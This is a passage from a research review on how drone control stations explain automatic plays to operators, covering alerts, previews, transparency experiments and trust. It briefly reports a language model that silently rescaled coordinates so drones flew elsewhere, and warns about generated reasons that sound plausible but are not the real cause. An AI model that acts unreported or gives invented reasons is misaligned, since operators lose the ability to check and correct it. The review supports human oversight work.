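A line on the map doesn't help an operator who is reading the chat. IMPACT shows alerts about a vehicle's status as text over the display, and a designer could announce an automatic play in the same place, with a tone to draw attention.

An alert takes more time than reading it does, because the operator has to stop another job and then find their place in it again. If that adds 6 seconds, each alert takes 10 seconds, and the threshold in the example rises from 9% to 22%. An alert for every automatic play would then be worthwhile only if the operator would otherwise trace at least about seven of the 30 plays.

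When a drone couldn't carry out its automatic return, DroneResponse displayed the message "RTL command failed, need human control to prevent crash" (RTL means "return to launch") and a blinking picture of a hand controller. Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would take control. The message works well because it gives both the problem and what the operator has to do. A relay alert could follow the same pattern by naming Falcon-42's weak link and the time left to choose another drone.

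The signal can be one the operator feels. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual cues, tactile cues, and both together for people monitoring automated ground and air vehicles for hazards. Tactile cues, whether alone or combined with visual ones, improved people's rated awareness compared with visual cues alone and didn't increase their workload. A buzz on the wrist might therefore get an operator to look at the relay sooner, but the screen would still have to show the reason.

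Alerts also compete for the operator's attention. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built software that advises a person using several drones to search for victims. In a preliminary experiment, they put the drones' alerts in one tab and the software's advice in another. Operators felt they had to respond to the many alerts and often missed important advice. The researchers then combined the two in a single list, with light green for the drones' alerts and light orange for the advice.

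Operators could easily miss the reasons for automatic plays too if those reasons had their own panel. A single list is probably better, but the main evaluation used only the combined list, so it doesn't measure how many more messages people noticed with it. A busy list also pushes older messages out of view. If the reason for the relay appears only there, it may have scrolled away by the time the operator notices the gap at the fence.

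### Colours that link a play to its task

Another design connects the play to the task that caused it, so that the operator can go from one to the other without guessing.

IMPACT's redesigned task manager uses colour to show the reason. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* reports that Frost's 24 participants gave the original version 4.42 out of 5 for clear next steps, 4.46 for putting tasks in a sensible order of priority, 4.38 for its look and feel, and 4.04 for the clarity of its icons. These are good scores for a display that helps people divide up work, but none of them measures whether participants could tell why a play had started.

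The participants' three requests are more useful here: less need to "drill down" into a task for important details, a clearer link between tasks and plays, and a quicker way to see who had which task. The designers responded by:

- adding a bar under each task's icon, with a section for each step that fills in when somebody completes it
- giving each task its own colour, which all the plays called for that task share
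- sorting tasks into columns according to who is responsible for them.

An operator can also click a section of the bar to see the details of that step.

Matching an orange drone to an orange task takes very little attention, because the operator has nothing to read until they find the task. But colours become harder to tell apart as tasks accumulate, and a colour-blind operator would need another cue, such as a number on both icons. The colour also identifies only the task, and the task's window might show little more than "communications relay".

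The new columns could cause a more serious problem for automatic plays. Participants disagreed about whether the window should show their teammates' tasks, although all valued being able to look those tasks up. The redesign therefore shows only the operator's own tasks and shared tasks unless the operator opens the other columns. If a designer treated the software as a teammate, the task behind an automatic relay would be in a hidden column, and the operator would see a drone in a colour that matched nothing in the window. Designers could avoid this by listing a task as shared whenever it takes a vehicle from the operator's patrols.

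The designers had not yet tested the new display, but they expected people to perform better with it than with the old one and proposed comparing the two. For automatic plays, such a test should also measure how quickly people find the task behind a play they didn't call.

### A spoken announcement

In Allied IMPACT, a virtual human on one of the station's screens could describe an event aloud, with captions and a map that highlighted the places and vehicles involved. The operator could therefore hear the reason for a play while looking at something else.

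The speech came from the provenance record, which stores how each message and decision led to the next. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the software converted this record into a second graph using rhetorical structure theory, which describes what each part of an account contributes to the whole. For instance, one part may state the main event and another its cause or background.

The software starts with the event that needs explaining and follows the links in the record back from it. It arranges what it finds as a tree, with the main event at the root and more detail at each level further out. It can then shorten the account by cutting off branches, and the rest still makes sense because its parts are still connected.

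For the relay, the root might be "The north fence drone is leaving to act as a relay". The next level could add that the plan monitor requested the relay so that Falcon-42's surveillance could continue, and the third could add COMPACT's range warning. Templates supply the wording, and the virtual human reads out as many levels as the operator needs. The software also keeps a model of what the operator already knows so it can leave out familiar details.

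At the 2018 exercise, the developers demonstrated the system with a change to an intelligence report. In one message, the software notified the operator that an aircraft's task needed another look and explained how the change had led to this, so the operator didn't have to connect two separate messages.

Speech lets the operator look elsewhere while listening, but it takes longer than reading, and the operator can't skip ahead. At 150 words a minute, a 32-word announcement takes about 13 seconds, which is nearly half the time available if the operator has 30 seconds to swap the drones. The announcement may also overlap with a colleague's speech or the operator's own voice commands. Allied IMPACT reduced this problem by first showing a notice that an explanation was available, so the operator could choose when to hear it. An operator too busy to listen would have only the notice, so it should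 contain the main reason.

Shortening the account can remove the reason the operator needs. In the relay's record, the range warning comes several steps before the drone moves. If the software kept only the steps closest to the movement, the operator would learn which programs had passed the job along but not that Falcon-42 was about to lose contact. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that shortening a large record to a manageable length may remove details that people need to understand a result or trust it appropriately. A designer could prevent this by always keeping the event that started the sequence, however far back it is.

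The virtual human's manner is another difficulty. The developers thought its behaviour could convey urgency, risk or uncertainty. A worried face might get a quick response to a real loss of contact, but it would be just as convincing when COMPACT had the wrong mast position.

The developers chose a simple case to demonstrate the system and did not report testing whether the narration helped operators understand plays better or faster.

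### Details on request

Cunningham and colleagues' 2019 visualisation lets people explore the same information at their own pace. Time runs from left to right, and each person, program or object has its own row. Boxes on the rows describe what one did to another, such as "plan monitor requested relay". The first view is a summary. Clicking an activity on a person's row reveals the programs involved, and clicking again reveals the messages between them. Hovering over an item shows a card with its properties.

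This display takes up no space or attention until the operator opens it, and it can hold far more information than a line on the map. It suits somebody who wants to know whether the range limit was right or who set the working agreement. The work was preliminary and included no user study. The developers still had to find out how well the display worked with very large records, and a row for every program in Allied IMPACT could quickly fill the screen.

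People may want an explanation as well as a history. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tested explanations for people who supervise a ship's collision-avoidance system. The explanations compared the system's proposed manoeuvre with the original route or another option. Participants, including senior deck officers, generally found them helpful and satisfying but also reported a higher workload.

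One participant paid little attention to the explanations because the ship's path on the screen was clear enough. Another thought they would help with several ships at once and could shorten reaction times. Both views make sense and support keeping a comparison one click away. Operators will rarely need one for a detour round a closed zone, but they may for the choice of relay drone.

Asking a question by voice or text might be quicker than clicking through several levels. IMPACT's operators kept using voice queries to answer the commander even though the system got many of their words wrong. But a conversation could make people trust a bad answer. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that earlier research had largely overlooked how conversational and dashboard interfaces compare in their effects on people's understanding and reliance.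 For an operator with 30 seconds, a button marked "Why?" beside the play seems safer, because it needs no speech recognition and always gives the same kind of answer.

An operator has to suspect something before asking for details. A relay that looks sensible but leaves the wrong patrol uncovered will seldom prompt a question. Even suspicious people check less when busy. In the DroneResponse study, more than 80% of the crowd workers looked at the camera pictures, or wanted to, when one drone reported an event. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% reported viewing both sets of pictures. Requests therefore work well for the rest of an explanation, but the operator needs to see the first few words without asking.

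### A preview with time to object

The station could also show the reason before the play begins. IMPACT already draws proposed routes as dashed lines, so a dashed line could run from the north fence to the relay position, with "Falcon-42 losing radio in 3 min" and a countdown beside it. The drone would leave when the countdown ended unless the operator clicked to stop it.

This falls between asking for approval and acting at once. The operator can keep the drone at the fence without recalling it, and the play still goes ahead if nobody is free to click. However, this approach delays every play, and making a small decision before a deadline interrupts the operator more than reading a line of text.

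The delay has to fit the time available. In the relay example, the fence drone has a minute to spare and the fuel dump drone has 30 seconds. A 20-second preview leaves the fence drone 40 seconds. If the operator objects at the last moment, the fuel dump drone can still arrive with 10 seconds to spare. With a preview longer than 30 seconds, the operator could reject the first drone when it is too late to send the second. If Falcon-42 has already lost contact, any preview prolongs the loss of contact.

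The default action when the countdown ends matters as much as the countdown's length. Barr and colleagues also used a time limit in their drone search system. When a drone saw something that might be a person, it sent the operator a low-confidence alert that would expire and kept scanning around the object. If the drone became more confident, it sent a stronger alert and waited for the operator. Otherwise it dismissed the sighting. If the operator did nothing about the first alert, the outcome depended on what the drone saw next, whereas doing nothing in the relay preview lets the drone go, even if the operator never saw the countdown.

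Operators can also stop reading previews out of habit. After watching 29 good plays count down to zero, an operator will probably let the thirtieth start without reading the reason. One remedy is to make operators stop and think before they can continue. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* describes this technique as a way to encourage more thoughtful use of explanations. For example, the station could ask the operator to choose between the north fence and the fuel dump. That would expose the conflict with the hole in the fence, but it would be far too much work for every small reroute.

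### How much to show, and when

A station that used all these displays for every play would overwhelm the operator. Supervising many vehicles is already a strain. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised drones with a mixed-reality display that laid out the fleet over a model of the site. They were less aware of the drones' status with larger fleets than with five drones. Inspections per drone fell slightly when the fleet grew from five to 10 and more sharply when it grew to 15. An Allied IMPACT operator may have to watch 17 vehicles in addition to reading any reasons on the screen.

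The station can show the reason for a small detour in a line of text beside it, which the operator can read later. A relay that takes a drone from the fence deserves an alert, because the operator has only 30 seconds to choose another drone. Delaying the alert until the operator finished at the gate would avoid an interruption but could use up that time.

DroneResponse set the amount of detail according to the software's confidence, so high-confidence decisions came with only the short note. This saves the operator's attention but provides the least evidence when the software is confident and wrong. In video 3, the software had high confidence in its detection of mist that didn't exist, and only two of the seven experts caught the error. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving priority to actions with serious consequences. That is a better guide for relays, because the software can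 take the wrong drone even when its range prediction is right.

The station could also adjust how much detail it shows to suit the operator. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a decision aid that varied its level of detail according to estimates of a person's trust and workload. Neither can be observed directly, so the software inferred trust from agreement with its recommendations and high workload from slow responses.

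To build the model, the researchers asked people to search buildings that might contain gunmen. Each person did three missions of 15 buildings, and a robot recommended light or heavy armour for each building. A search took about 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting a gunman while wearing light armour added 20 seconds. If the chance of a gunman is *q*, a search in light armour takes 3 + 20*q* seconds on average, so heavy armour is quicker when *q* is above 20%.

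Akash and colleagues tested software that adjusted how much detail a robot gave with its recommendations. At the lowest level, the robot reported only whether gunmen were present and which armour to use. The next level added a bar that showed how much danger the robot had sensed, which could help a person decide whether to follow a doubtful recommendation. The software used a model that treated the person's trust and workload as either low or high and estimated how the recommendation, the robot's last result and the level of detail would change them. It could then choose the level for the next building. The researchers compared three policies for choosing the level with an aid that didn't adapt, and found that adjusting the detail could improve the team's performance.

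This would be harder to do in Allied IMPACT. The people searching buildings had to accept or reject every recommendation, so the software always had an answer to learn from. When a relay starts by itself, an operator who trusts it and one who hasn't noticed it both do nothing. Software that treated inaction as trust would misjudge the operator who hadn't noticed. A slow response is also ambiguous, because the operator may be overloaded or may be checking the hole in the fence before deciding. A preview that asks for a click would provide better information, but only from operators who had time to respond.

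Adjusting the display to the operator's workload can also cause confusion. If the software hides the reason for a play when the operator seems too busy to read it, an operator who normally sees a reason beside each play might assume that a colleague called this one. The station could avoid this by always showing the trigger in the same place and varying only the extra detail.

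## What experiments found when systems stated their reasons

Most experiments on stated reasons have used software that recommends a plan and waits for an answer. In the experiment closest to IMPACT, people made better decisions when the software gave its reasons, and took no longer to make them. Other experiments found smaller benefits or none, and in one, an extra detail led people to accept more bad advice. It is less certain that the benefits extend to a play that is already running, because an operator can accept such a play without noticing it.

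### What the experiments measured

A correct acceptance is going along with the software when it is right, and a correct rejection is overruling it when it is wrong. For an automatic relay, accepting means leaving the play running, and rejecting means cancelling or changing it. People's reliance on the software is calibrated when they correctly accept and correctly reject at high rates. Either rate is easy to raise by itself. For example, someone who accepts every play will accept all the good ones, but also all the bad ones.

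Researchers usually measure response time from the software's message to the person's choice. For workload, many use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demands such as mental effort and time pressure. To measure situation awareness, some pause the simulation and ask factual questions, while others ask people to rate their own awareness. The two methods can give different results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which the factual questions showed a benefit from transparency and the self-ratings didn't. The paper suggests that self-ratings may reflect people's confidence more than their knowledge.

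Experiments usually measure trust with a questionnaire too, and a high score can be misleading. Suppose the software starts 20 relays, 10 of them useful and 10 mistaken. The table gives invented results for three versions of the station.

| | No reason | Reassuring reason | Informative reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 7) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Useful relays left running (of 10) | 7 | 10 | 9 |
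| Mistaken relays cancelled (of 10) | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 20) | 13 | 13 | 17 |

The reassuring reason might be "Relay needed for mission success". It raises trust the most, but operators make no more correct decisions than before, because they cancel fewer relays of both kinds. The informative reason gives Falcon-42's name and the time left. It raises trust less, but operators make four more correct decisions, so a researcher who measured only trust would choose the wrong design.

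### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the effect of stated reasons as part of the research for IMPACT. College students directed a simulated fleet of air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. The students had to compare the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and consider what the commander wanted. Before each mission they received four messages, two of which were relevant.

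Each student did eight missions with each of three versions of the display. The basic version showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, in text and a chart with a wedge for each factor, such as speed. The fullest version also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Plan A was the wrong choice in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. The percentages in the table come from Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The figures for the basic display are calculated from the gains she reports, and the last row combines the percentages for five good recommendations and three bad ones.

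| | Plans only | Reasons added | Reasons and uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejections | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Average correct decisions in eight missions | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Students with the basic display did only slightly better than if they had always chosen Plan A, which was correct in five out of eight missions. Students made about one more correct decision per eight missions when the display included reasons, and on average another half a correct decision when it also included uncertainty.

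The uncertainty information helped mainly with bad plans, raising correct rejections by 14 percentage points but correct acceptances by only two. Bhaskara concludes that the information encouraged people to question the agent. For the relay, a note that the prediction assumes the boat will keep heading out to sea might have a similar effect.

The students' response times didn't increase, and neither their ratings nor their eye movements showed a higher workload. They also had more trust in the agent's ability to choose plans with the fullest display than with the basic one.

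This is good evidence that reasons help people judge a recommendation, but the agent was wrong far more often than a usable planner would be. Suppose the software is right a share *r* of the time, and people with the fullest display keep the same acceptance and rejection rates. Their share of correct decisions would be

0.89*r* + 0.81(1 − *r*).

Someone who accepted every plan would be right a share *r* of the time, and the people using the display do better than that only if *r* is below about 0.88. If the software were right 95% of the time, they would do worse, because they would reject 11% of the good plans. But people would probably accept more of both good and bad plans as the software became more reliable. Accepting everything might also be a poor policy if one bad play did much more harm than several needless cancellations.

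The information the agent displayed was always accurate. When its plan was wrong, it was because the plan left out a relevant fact, as when a relay takes a drone away from a hole in the fence that only the operator knows about. The experiment didn't test mistakes in which the stated reason is itself false, such as a relay based on the wrong position for a radio mast. Students who did well at catching the first kind of mistake might have done much worse with the second.

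### Adding predictions and uncertainty

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) repeated the base defence experiment with a different display and different comparisons. They moved most of the explanation to a separate area below the map, where it appeared as text and sliding bars.

All three versions of this display gave reasons. The agent might explain, for instance, that a drone called Hawk was the fastest and that a ground vehicle called Panther could avoid pedestrians. The middle version added predictions, such as Hawk arriving first. The fullest version also included what the agent didn't know and what it had assumed instead. In one example, it didn't know how long a search would take and had assumed that the vehicles would find the missing man quickly.

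*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that people again performed best with the fullest version, and their workload didn't increase. But this time they took significantly longer to respond when the display gave more information, which suggests they were reading it. The new layout may have contributed, since people had to look away from the map to read most of the explanation. A few extra seconds would matter a lot to an operator with 30 seconds to swap relay drones, though little to one choosing a plan for a routine patrol.

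Because every version gave reasons, the experiment can't show how much people gain from having a reason at all. Like Mercado and colleagues' results, it supports adding the software's assumptions to a reason.

In an earlier paper on the work, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues warned that showing uncertainty could reduce both trust and usability ratings. Bhaskara notes that the fullest version of the display got the lowest usability scores, although these early results were reported without a significance test. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two experiments with similar displays, found that trust rose with transparency but rose no further when the display included uncertainty. A lower trust score would be acceptable if people also caught more mistakes.

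### What 17 experiments agree on

Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for every peer-reviewed experiment on transparency in safety-critical work published from 2000 to the start of January 2021. Their search returned 1,714 records, and 17 studies met their criteria. About half came from military research. The reviewers grouped the studies by what participants had to do.

| Participants' job | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
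|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the software's proposals | 6 | Better decisions in three studies | No change | Measured in only one study, with mixed results |
| Supervise the software and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better, but worse in one experiment | Often lower, but higher in one study | Better or unchanged |
| Only monitor the software | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

Most consistently, transparency helped people evaluate proposals without adding to their workload. Some studies found no improvement in decision accuracy, but none found a decline. The effect on response times was less consistent. With more transparency, people responded to proposals faster in two studies, more slowly in one and at about the same speed in another.

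The reviewers couldn't estimate the average benefit because the studies reported their statistics too differently to combine. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and a simple count of favourable studies gives the smallest as much weight as the largest. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who weren't experts in the work, usually students or local residents. A trained operator may need fewer explanations than a student, or may make better use of them.

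Explanations also have to contain something people don't already know. In one study the reviewers describe, a robot reported what it saw and which way it was turning. Adding that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision" didn't improve people's awareness, presumably because they could already guess why a robot would turn away from an obstacle. Similarly, a message that a relay drone had left "to relay signals" wouldn't help an operator who could already see the relay icon.

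Explanations can also require extra effort. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, people reported a higher workload with the comparisons, perhaps because weighing two options takes more thought than reading a single reason.

### Trust from a good record and trust from explanations

An operator may trust the software because its earlier plays were good or because its reasons make sense. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, separated these two sources of trust. Thirty-two people did tasks with a simulated swarm of drones, and the researchers varied how reliable and transparent the swarm was.

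Trust based on the swarm's reliability and trust based on its transparency were both associated with greater reliance on the swarm and quicker responses. When the swarm was wrong, people whose trust came from its reliability made fewer correct rejections as their trust increased, while those whose trust came from its transparency made more.

Hussein and colleagues conclude that a swarm needs to be transparent when people take part in its decisions, especially when it is highly reliable. Although reliable software has fewer mistakes to explain, people also have less reason to check it, as in the earlier experiment on complacency and engine gauges.

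The result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that trust based on explanations makes people better at catching mistakes. Careful people may both read explanations more closely and reject more bad recommendations, and thirty-two participants are rather few for separating these possibilities. Still, in Mercado and colleagues' study, the same students caught more mistakes when the researchers gave them more information, which makes it more likely that explanations were at least part of the cause.

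Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, studied 19 teams, each with two students and a software agent. The teams placed pins on a map of Denver to show where police resources could prevent the most crime. The agent placed some of the pins, and either student could move them.

Both the agent's reliability and its explanations affected how much the students trusted it, and the explanations didn't make the work more mentally demanding. When the agent communicated less, the students' trust in each other also fell. This could matter at a control station where several people can start plays. An operator who sees an unexplained relay may suspect that a colleague took the drone without asking.

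### When extra information leads people to accept mistakes

Two experiments with a route-planning agent called RoboLeader show that a small addition to a reason can undo its benefit. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe participants who guided a convoy through a simulated environment while doing several other jobs. RoboLeader sometimes recommended changing route. One group received only the recommendation, another also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third received the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

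In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the new one. Those given only the reason accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than either other group. Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit. Bhaskara notes that those given both didn't accept significantly fewer bad recommendations than those given no reason.

The group that caught the most mistakes also reported the least trust in RoboLeader, so ranking the displays by trust would have put the best one last.

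Oddly, the age of a report made people less careful, even though an old report is a good reason for doubt. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may have overwhelmed people. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues emphasise that the time was ambiguous, because after an hour the fog could have cleared or become worse, and participants had to work out which was more likely.

A designer should remove the time if people had too much to read, but explain it if they didn't know what to make of it, perhaps with "this report is an hour old, so the fog may have cleared". The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because no group saw a longer but clearer message.

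In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons made little difference to how often they accepted bad recommendations. Among people who received reasons, those who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse. Participants could compare the routes, so they had less need for RoboLeader's reason, and some may have relied on it instead of checking. For a relay, the first experiment is probably the better guide, because the map shows little of the problem.

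Incorrect information can also make people slower to act on later messages. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, studied 30 people in a driving simulator. The car mostly drove itself but sometimes prompted the driver to take over, for example in fog. A small robot explained to the driver what was happening and why. All of its information was accurate for half the drivers, but a third of it was wrong for the other half.

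Drivers who received accurate information took over more quickly. They also complied with more requests from one version of the robot, but drivers ignored only nine of about 240 requests in the whole experiment, so that difference depends on very few decisions. The difference in speed is more useful, because a relay operator who has seen several false range warnings may hesitate when a true one appears.

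Taylor and colleagues also compared giving the reason at once with giving it only if the driver asked. Drivers found the robot more natural, and thought it responded faster, when it waited for a question. But everyone first used the version that gave reasons at once, so they would know what they could ask for. By the second drive they were more familiar with the car and had already heard the sort of reasons it gave. The study is therefore weak evidence for hiding the reason for a play until a new operator asks.

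### From recommendations to plays already running

The students in Mercado and colleagues' experiment had to choose a plan before the mission could continue, so the researchers knew that every acceptance was a decision. By contrast, an operator who leaves a relay running after it starts by itself may not have decided to.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, measured what can happen when software acts without approval. Their analysis covered 41 people who each worked with four simulated drones in a series of five-minute missions. The drones found soldiers and labelled them friendly, neutral or enemy, and about 92% of the labels were right.

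In the *consent* arrangement, the drone selected a label and the person had to confirm or change it. In the *veto* arrangement, the drone confirmed its own label and moved the sighting to a tab for solved events. The person could open that tab and correct the label, but didn't have to.

| | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified targets | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score (out of 100) | 54.0 | 52.6 |
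| Stress score | 7.4 | 8.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but people left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected under veto. This could be hard to see in overall accuracy because each mission had only two wrong labels among 24 targets, so missing one more would lower a person's accuracy by only about four percentage points.

This is the clearest evidence here that removing the approval step makes mistakes easier to miss. One participant also disliked "the drone making the choices for me". But the messages in both arrangements gave the drone's name and its chosen label without a reason, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reason would have helped people catch more mistakes under veto. They would also have had to open the solved tab to read it.

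*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, a 2018 study, included a condition in which control switched between the person and the swarm when performance declined. This resembles an automatic play because the switch is triggered by a drop in performance rather than by a command. But the researchers compared how different degrees of automation affected trust, not explanations of why control had switched.

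Researchers tested explanations for actions already under way using a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. The robot chose how to deal with obstacles while participants watched its display and the surroundings. Each participant used four displays. The simplest showed the robot's status, and the others successively added the main reason for its action, the predicted results and its uncertainty. The researchers paused the simulation to ask participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next.

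Bhaskara reports that adding just the reason to a display of the robot's status did not significantly improve understanding. When the display also included predictions, people understood the robot's reasoning better than with the reason alone, and they could better predict its future state. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement.

This supports telling a relay operator how long the drone will be away as well as why it left. It also weakens the assumption that any stated reason will improve understanding. The display showed the reason as an icon for the robot's main motive, such as saving time, which is less specific than "Falcon-42 losing radio in 3 min". Participants couldn't correct the robot, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would have stopped it at the right times.

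Three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, included in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, more closely resemble the operator's job. Licensed nuclear operators supervised automation in a simulated power plant and could step in when something went wrong. In two of the experiments, the automation controlled individual pieces of equipment. Displays that showed its activity next to that equipment led to faster responses and lower workload.

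In one of these two experiments, the automation also gave spoken messages. Operators rated their awareness higher when they heard what had failed and why than when they heard only what had failed or heard nothing. This is fairly direct support for stating a reason while automation is acting, though it relies on self-ratings.

In the third experiment, software ran the start-up of the whole plant. Some operators had separate displays listing what the software had done, what it was doing and what it would do next. The others had to infer this from the plant's instruments, much as an Allied IMPACT operator would infer the reason for a relay from the map. The displays didn't improve awareness or reduce workload, and operators who had them noticed fewer faults in the process and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators had trouble watching the plant and the software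 at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

The result suggests that automatic plays should not have their own explanation panel. It is less relevant to a few words beside the relay's icon, where the operator can see the drone and the reason together. The displays also described the software's activities in great detail, so operators may have needed a reason but had too much to read.

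Mercado and colleagues' main result probably applies to an operator who has noticed the relay and is deciding whether to keep it. Like the students, the operator has to compare the software's reasons with facts the software may not have. Information about assumptions should help for the same reason. The finding that explanations took no extra time is less likely to apply, because an operator has to stop working on the problem at the gate before reading anything. Bhaskara points out that researchers still needed to test whether time pressure or extra work would reduce the benefits of transparency.

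None of these experiments directly tests whether a stated reason helps an operator manage plays that start by themselves. A direct test would have some plays wait for approval and others start at once, with and without a reason in each case. The researchers would record which plays operators noticed, how long that took, and whether they left the good ones running and stopped the bad ones. Without a record of what operators noticed, someone who never saw a useful relay would be counted as having accepted it.

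Such a test would need many operators if the software made mistakes at a realistic rate. With 30 automatic plays an hour and one mistake in every 20, each operator would see an average of 1.5 bad plays an hour. Forty operators working an hour each would provide about 60 chances to catch a mistake, split among the four arrangements. Researchers can get more data by making the software wrong more often, as Mercado and colleagues did, but people who keep seeing mistakes are likely to check more carefully than an operator whose last 50 plays were fine.

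## Whether the stated reason is the real one

The agent in Mercado and colleagues' experiment always displayed accurate information, so the students never had to wonder whether its reasons were true. An operator at a working station can't assume that. The software may use its record of what it did to report the event that led to the play, or it may generate a plausible reason from the finished play.

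Suppose a relay starts because COMPACT predicts that Falcon-42 will lose radio contact. The recorded reason is "Falcon-42 losing radio in 3 min". A program that has only the finished play and a weather report might instead produce "Storm weakening Falcon-42's signal", which sounds just as sensible. An operator who reads the second reason could check the weather over the boat, find it clear and cancel a relay that Falcon-42 needs.

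The station should report the real reason even when it is a bad one. If the drone left because COMPACT had the wrong position for the radio mast and made a false prediction, reporting that prediction lets the operator check it and find the mistake. An operator who is told about a storm will check the weather instead.

### When a rule starts the play

In a rule-based program such as the plan monitor, the cause is easy to identify, because the play wouldn't have started if the value had stayed within its limit. A message that gives the broken limit and the strategy is therefore accurate, as long as the software fills it in with the values that triggered the rule.

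Developers can break that connection by writing the message separately from the rule. Suppose a rule requests a relay when an aircraft is three minutes from losing contact, and a programmer has typed "in 3 min" into the message. If an engineer later changes the limit to five minutes and forgets to update the message, every relay request will show the wrong deadline.

An accurate message can also be incomplete. The rule may require both a weak link and a free drone, and if no drone had been free, the plan monitor might have turned Falcon-42 around instead. "Falcon-42 losing radio" covers only the first condition. The omission is harmless if the operator agrees that the drone was free, but not if the software counts a drone on patrol as free and the operator doesn't.

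### When the software weighs many options

An optimiser scores possible plans and picks the best one it finds, so there may be no broken limit to report, but sometimes the reason is still simple. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 40 robots dealing with fires and casualties at a chemical plant. One ground vehicle had orders to fetch water when a drone spotted another source. The software calculated that the new source would cut the task from 40 seconds to 23 and redirected the vehicle. "Closer water source saves 17 seconds" would be an accurate reason.

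Checking whether the stated reason is the real one is harder when the choice depends on several quantities. Suppose an optimiser adds three penalties for each possible relay drone and picks the drone with the lowest total (the numbers are invented).

| Penalty | North fence drone | Fuel dump drone |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Low battery | 0 | 2.0 |
| Interrupted patrol | 1.5 | 0.3 |
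| Total | 3.5 | 4.8 |

"The north fence drone is closest" is true, but the planner chose it because of the fuel dump drone's battery. The fence drone would still win if travel times were equal, by 1.5 to 2.3, but would lose if the batteries were equal, by 3.5 to 2.8. An operator who reads "closest" may decide that half a minute doesn't matter, send the fuel dump drone instead, and lose the relay when that drone's battery runs down.

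The software can find the deciding penalty for two drones by repeating this sum, but it can't repeat it for every possible plan. Chen, Zhu and colleagues mention a small mission with 15 subtasks and five robots, which allows 5<sup>15</sup>, or about 30 billion, assignments if one robot does each subtask. No optimiser scores every one, so "best of the plans compared" is usually more accurate than "best plan".

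### Language models that task several drones

A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can turn an ordinary sentence into a plan for several vehicles. It has no list of limits and strategies from which to read a reason, but it can easily write one. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) lists generating explanations as one use of such models in drone systems.

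Some recent systems show the operator the plan without a reason. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), a language model tasks up to five simulated drones from a one-sentence request, such as to check some houses because one might be on fire. The model marks the places to inspect on a map, which the operator sees before the drones leave. Afterwards, the operator receives camera pictures of anything that looks like a fire, with their locations. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions.

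In an early prototype, the model also wrote the code that sent the drones out. One model rescaled the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. "Checking the houses" would have accurately described the purpose of that model's plan, even though the drones flew somewhere else. Sautenkov and colleagues then used a fixed program to dispatch the drones. Their software also discards any answer that places several buildings in an evenly spaced line, because the model probably made them up.

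Other systems give the operator text that a model has written. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a prototype for firefighting, search and rescue, and guarding power plants. One agent keeps a schedule, so a command such as "Return all drones to base at 18:00" can take effect hours after it is given. The operator previews and confirms every request that would move a drone. After each command, another agent writes a summary of what the system did. The software stores this summary and uses it to interpret later commands, so a mistake in it could mislead the operator and also cause errors in later plans.

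The design closest to an automatic play is *UAVGENT* (2026), in which a language model checks whether the drones are doing what the human intended and corrects any deviation itself. The human gives a new command only when something major changes. If a drone turned because the model classified its behavior as a deviation, there might be no broken limit to show as the reason. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) proposes going further, with one model producing both a drone's actions and its interpretations. Those interpretations could be right, but they wouldn't be independent evidence of why the drone acted.

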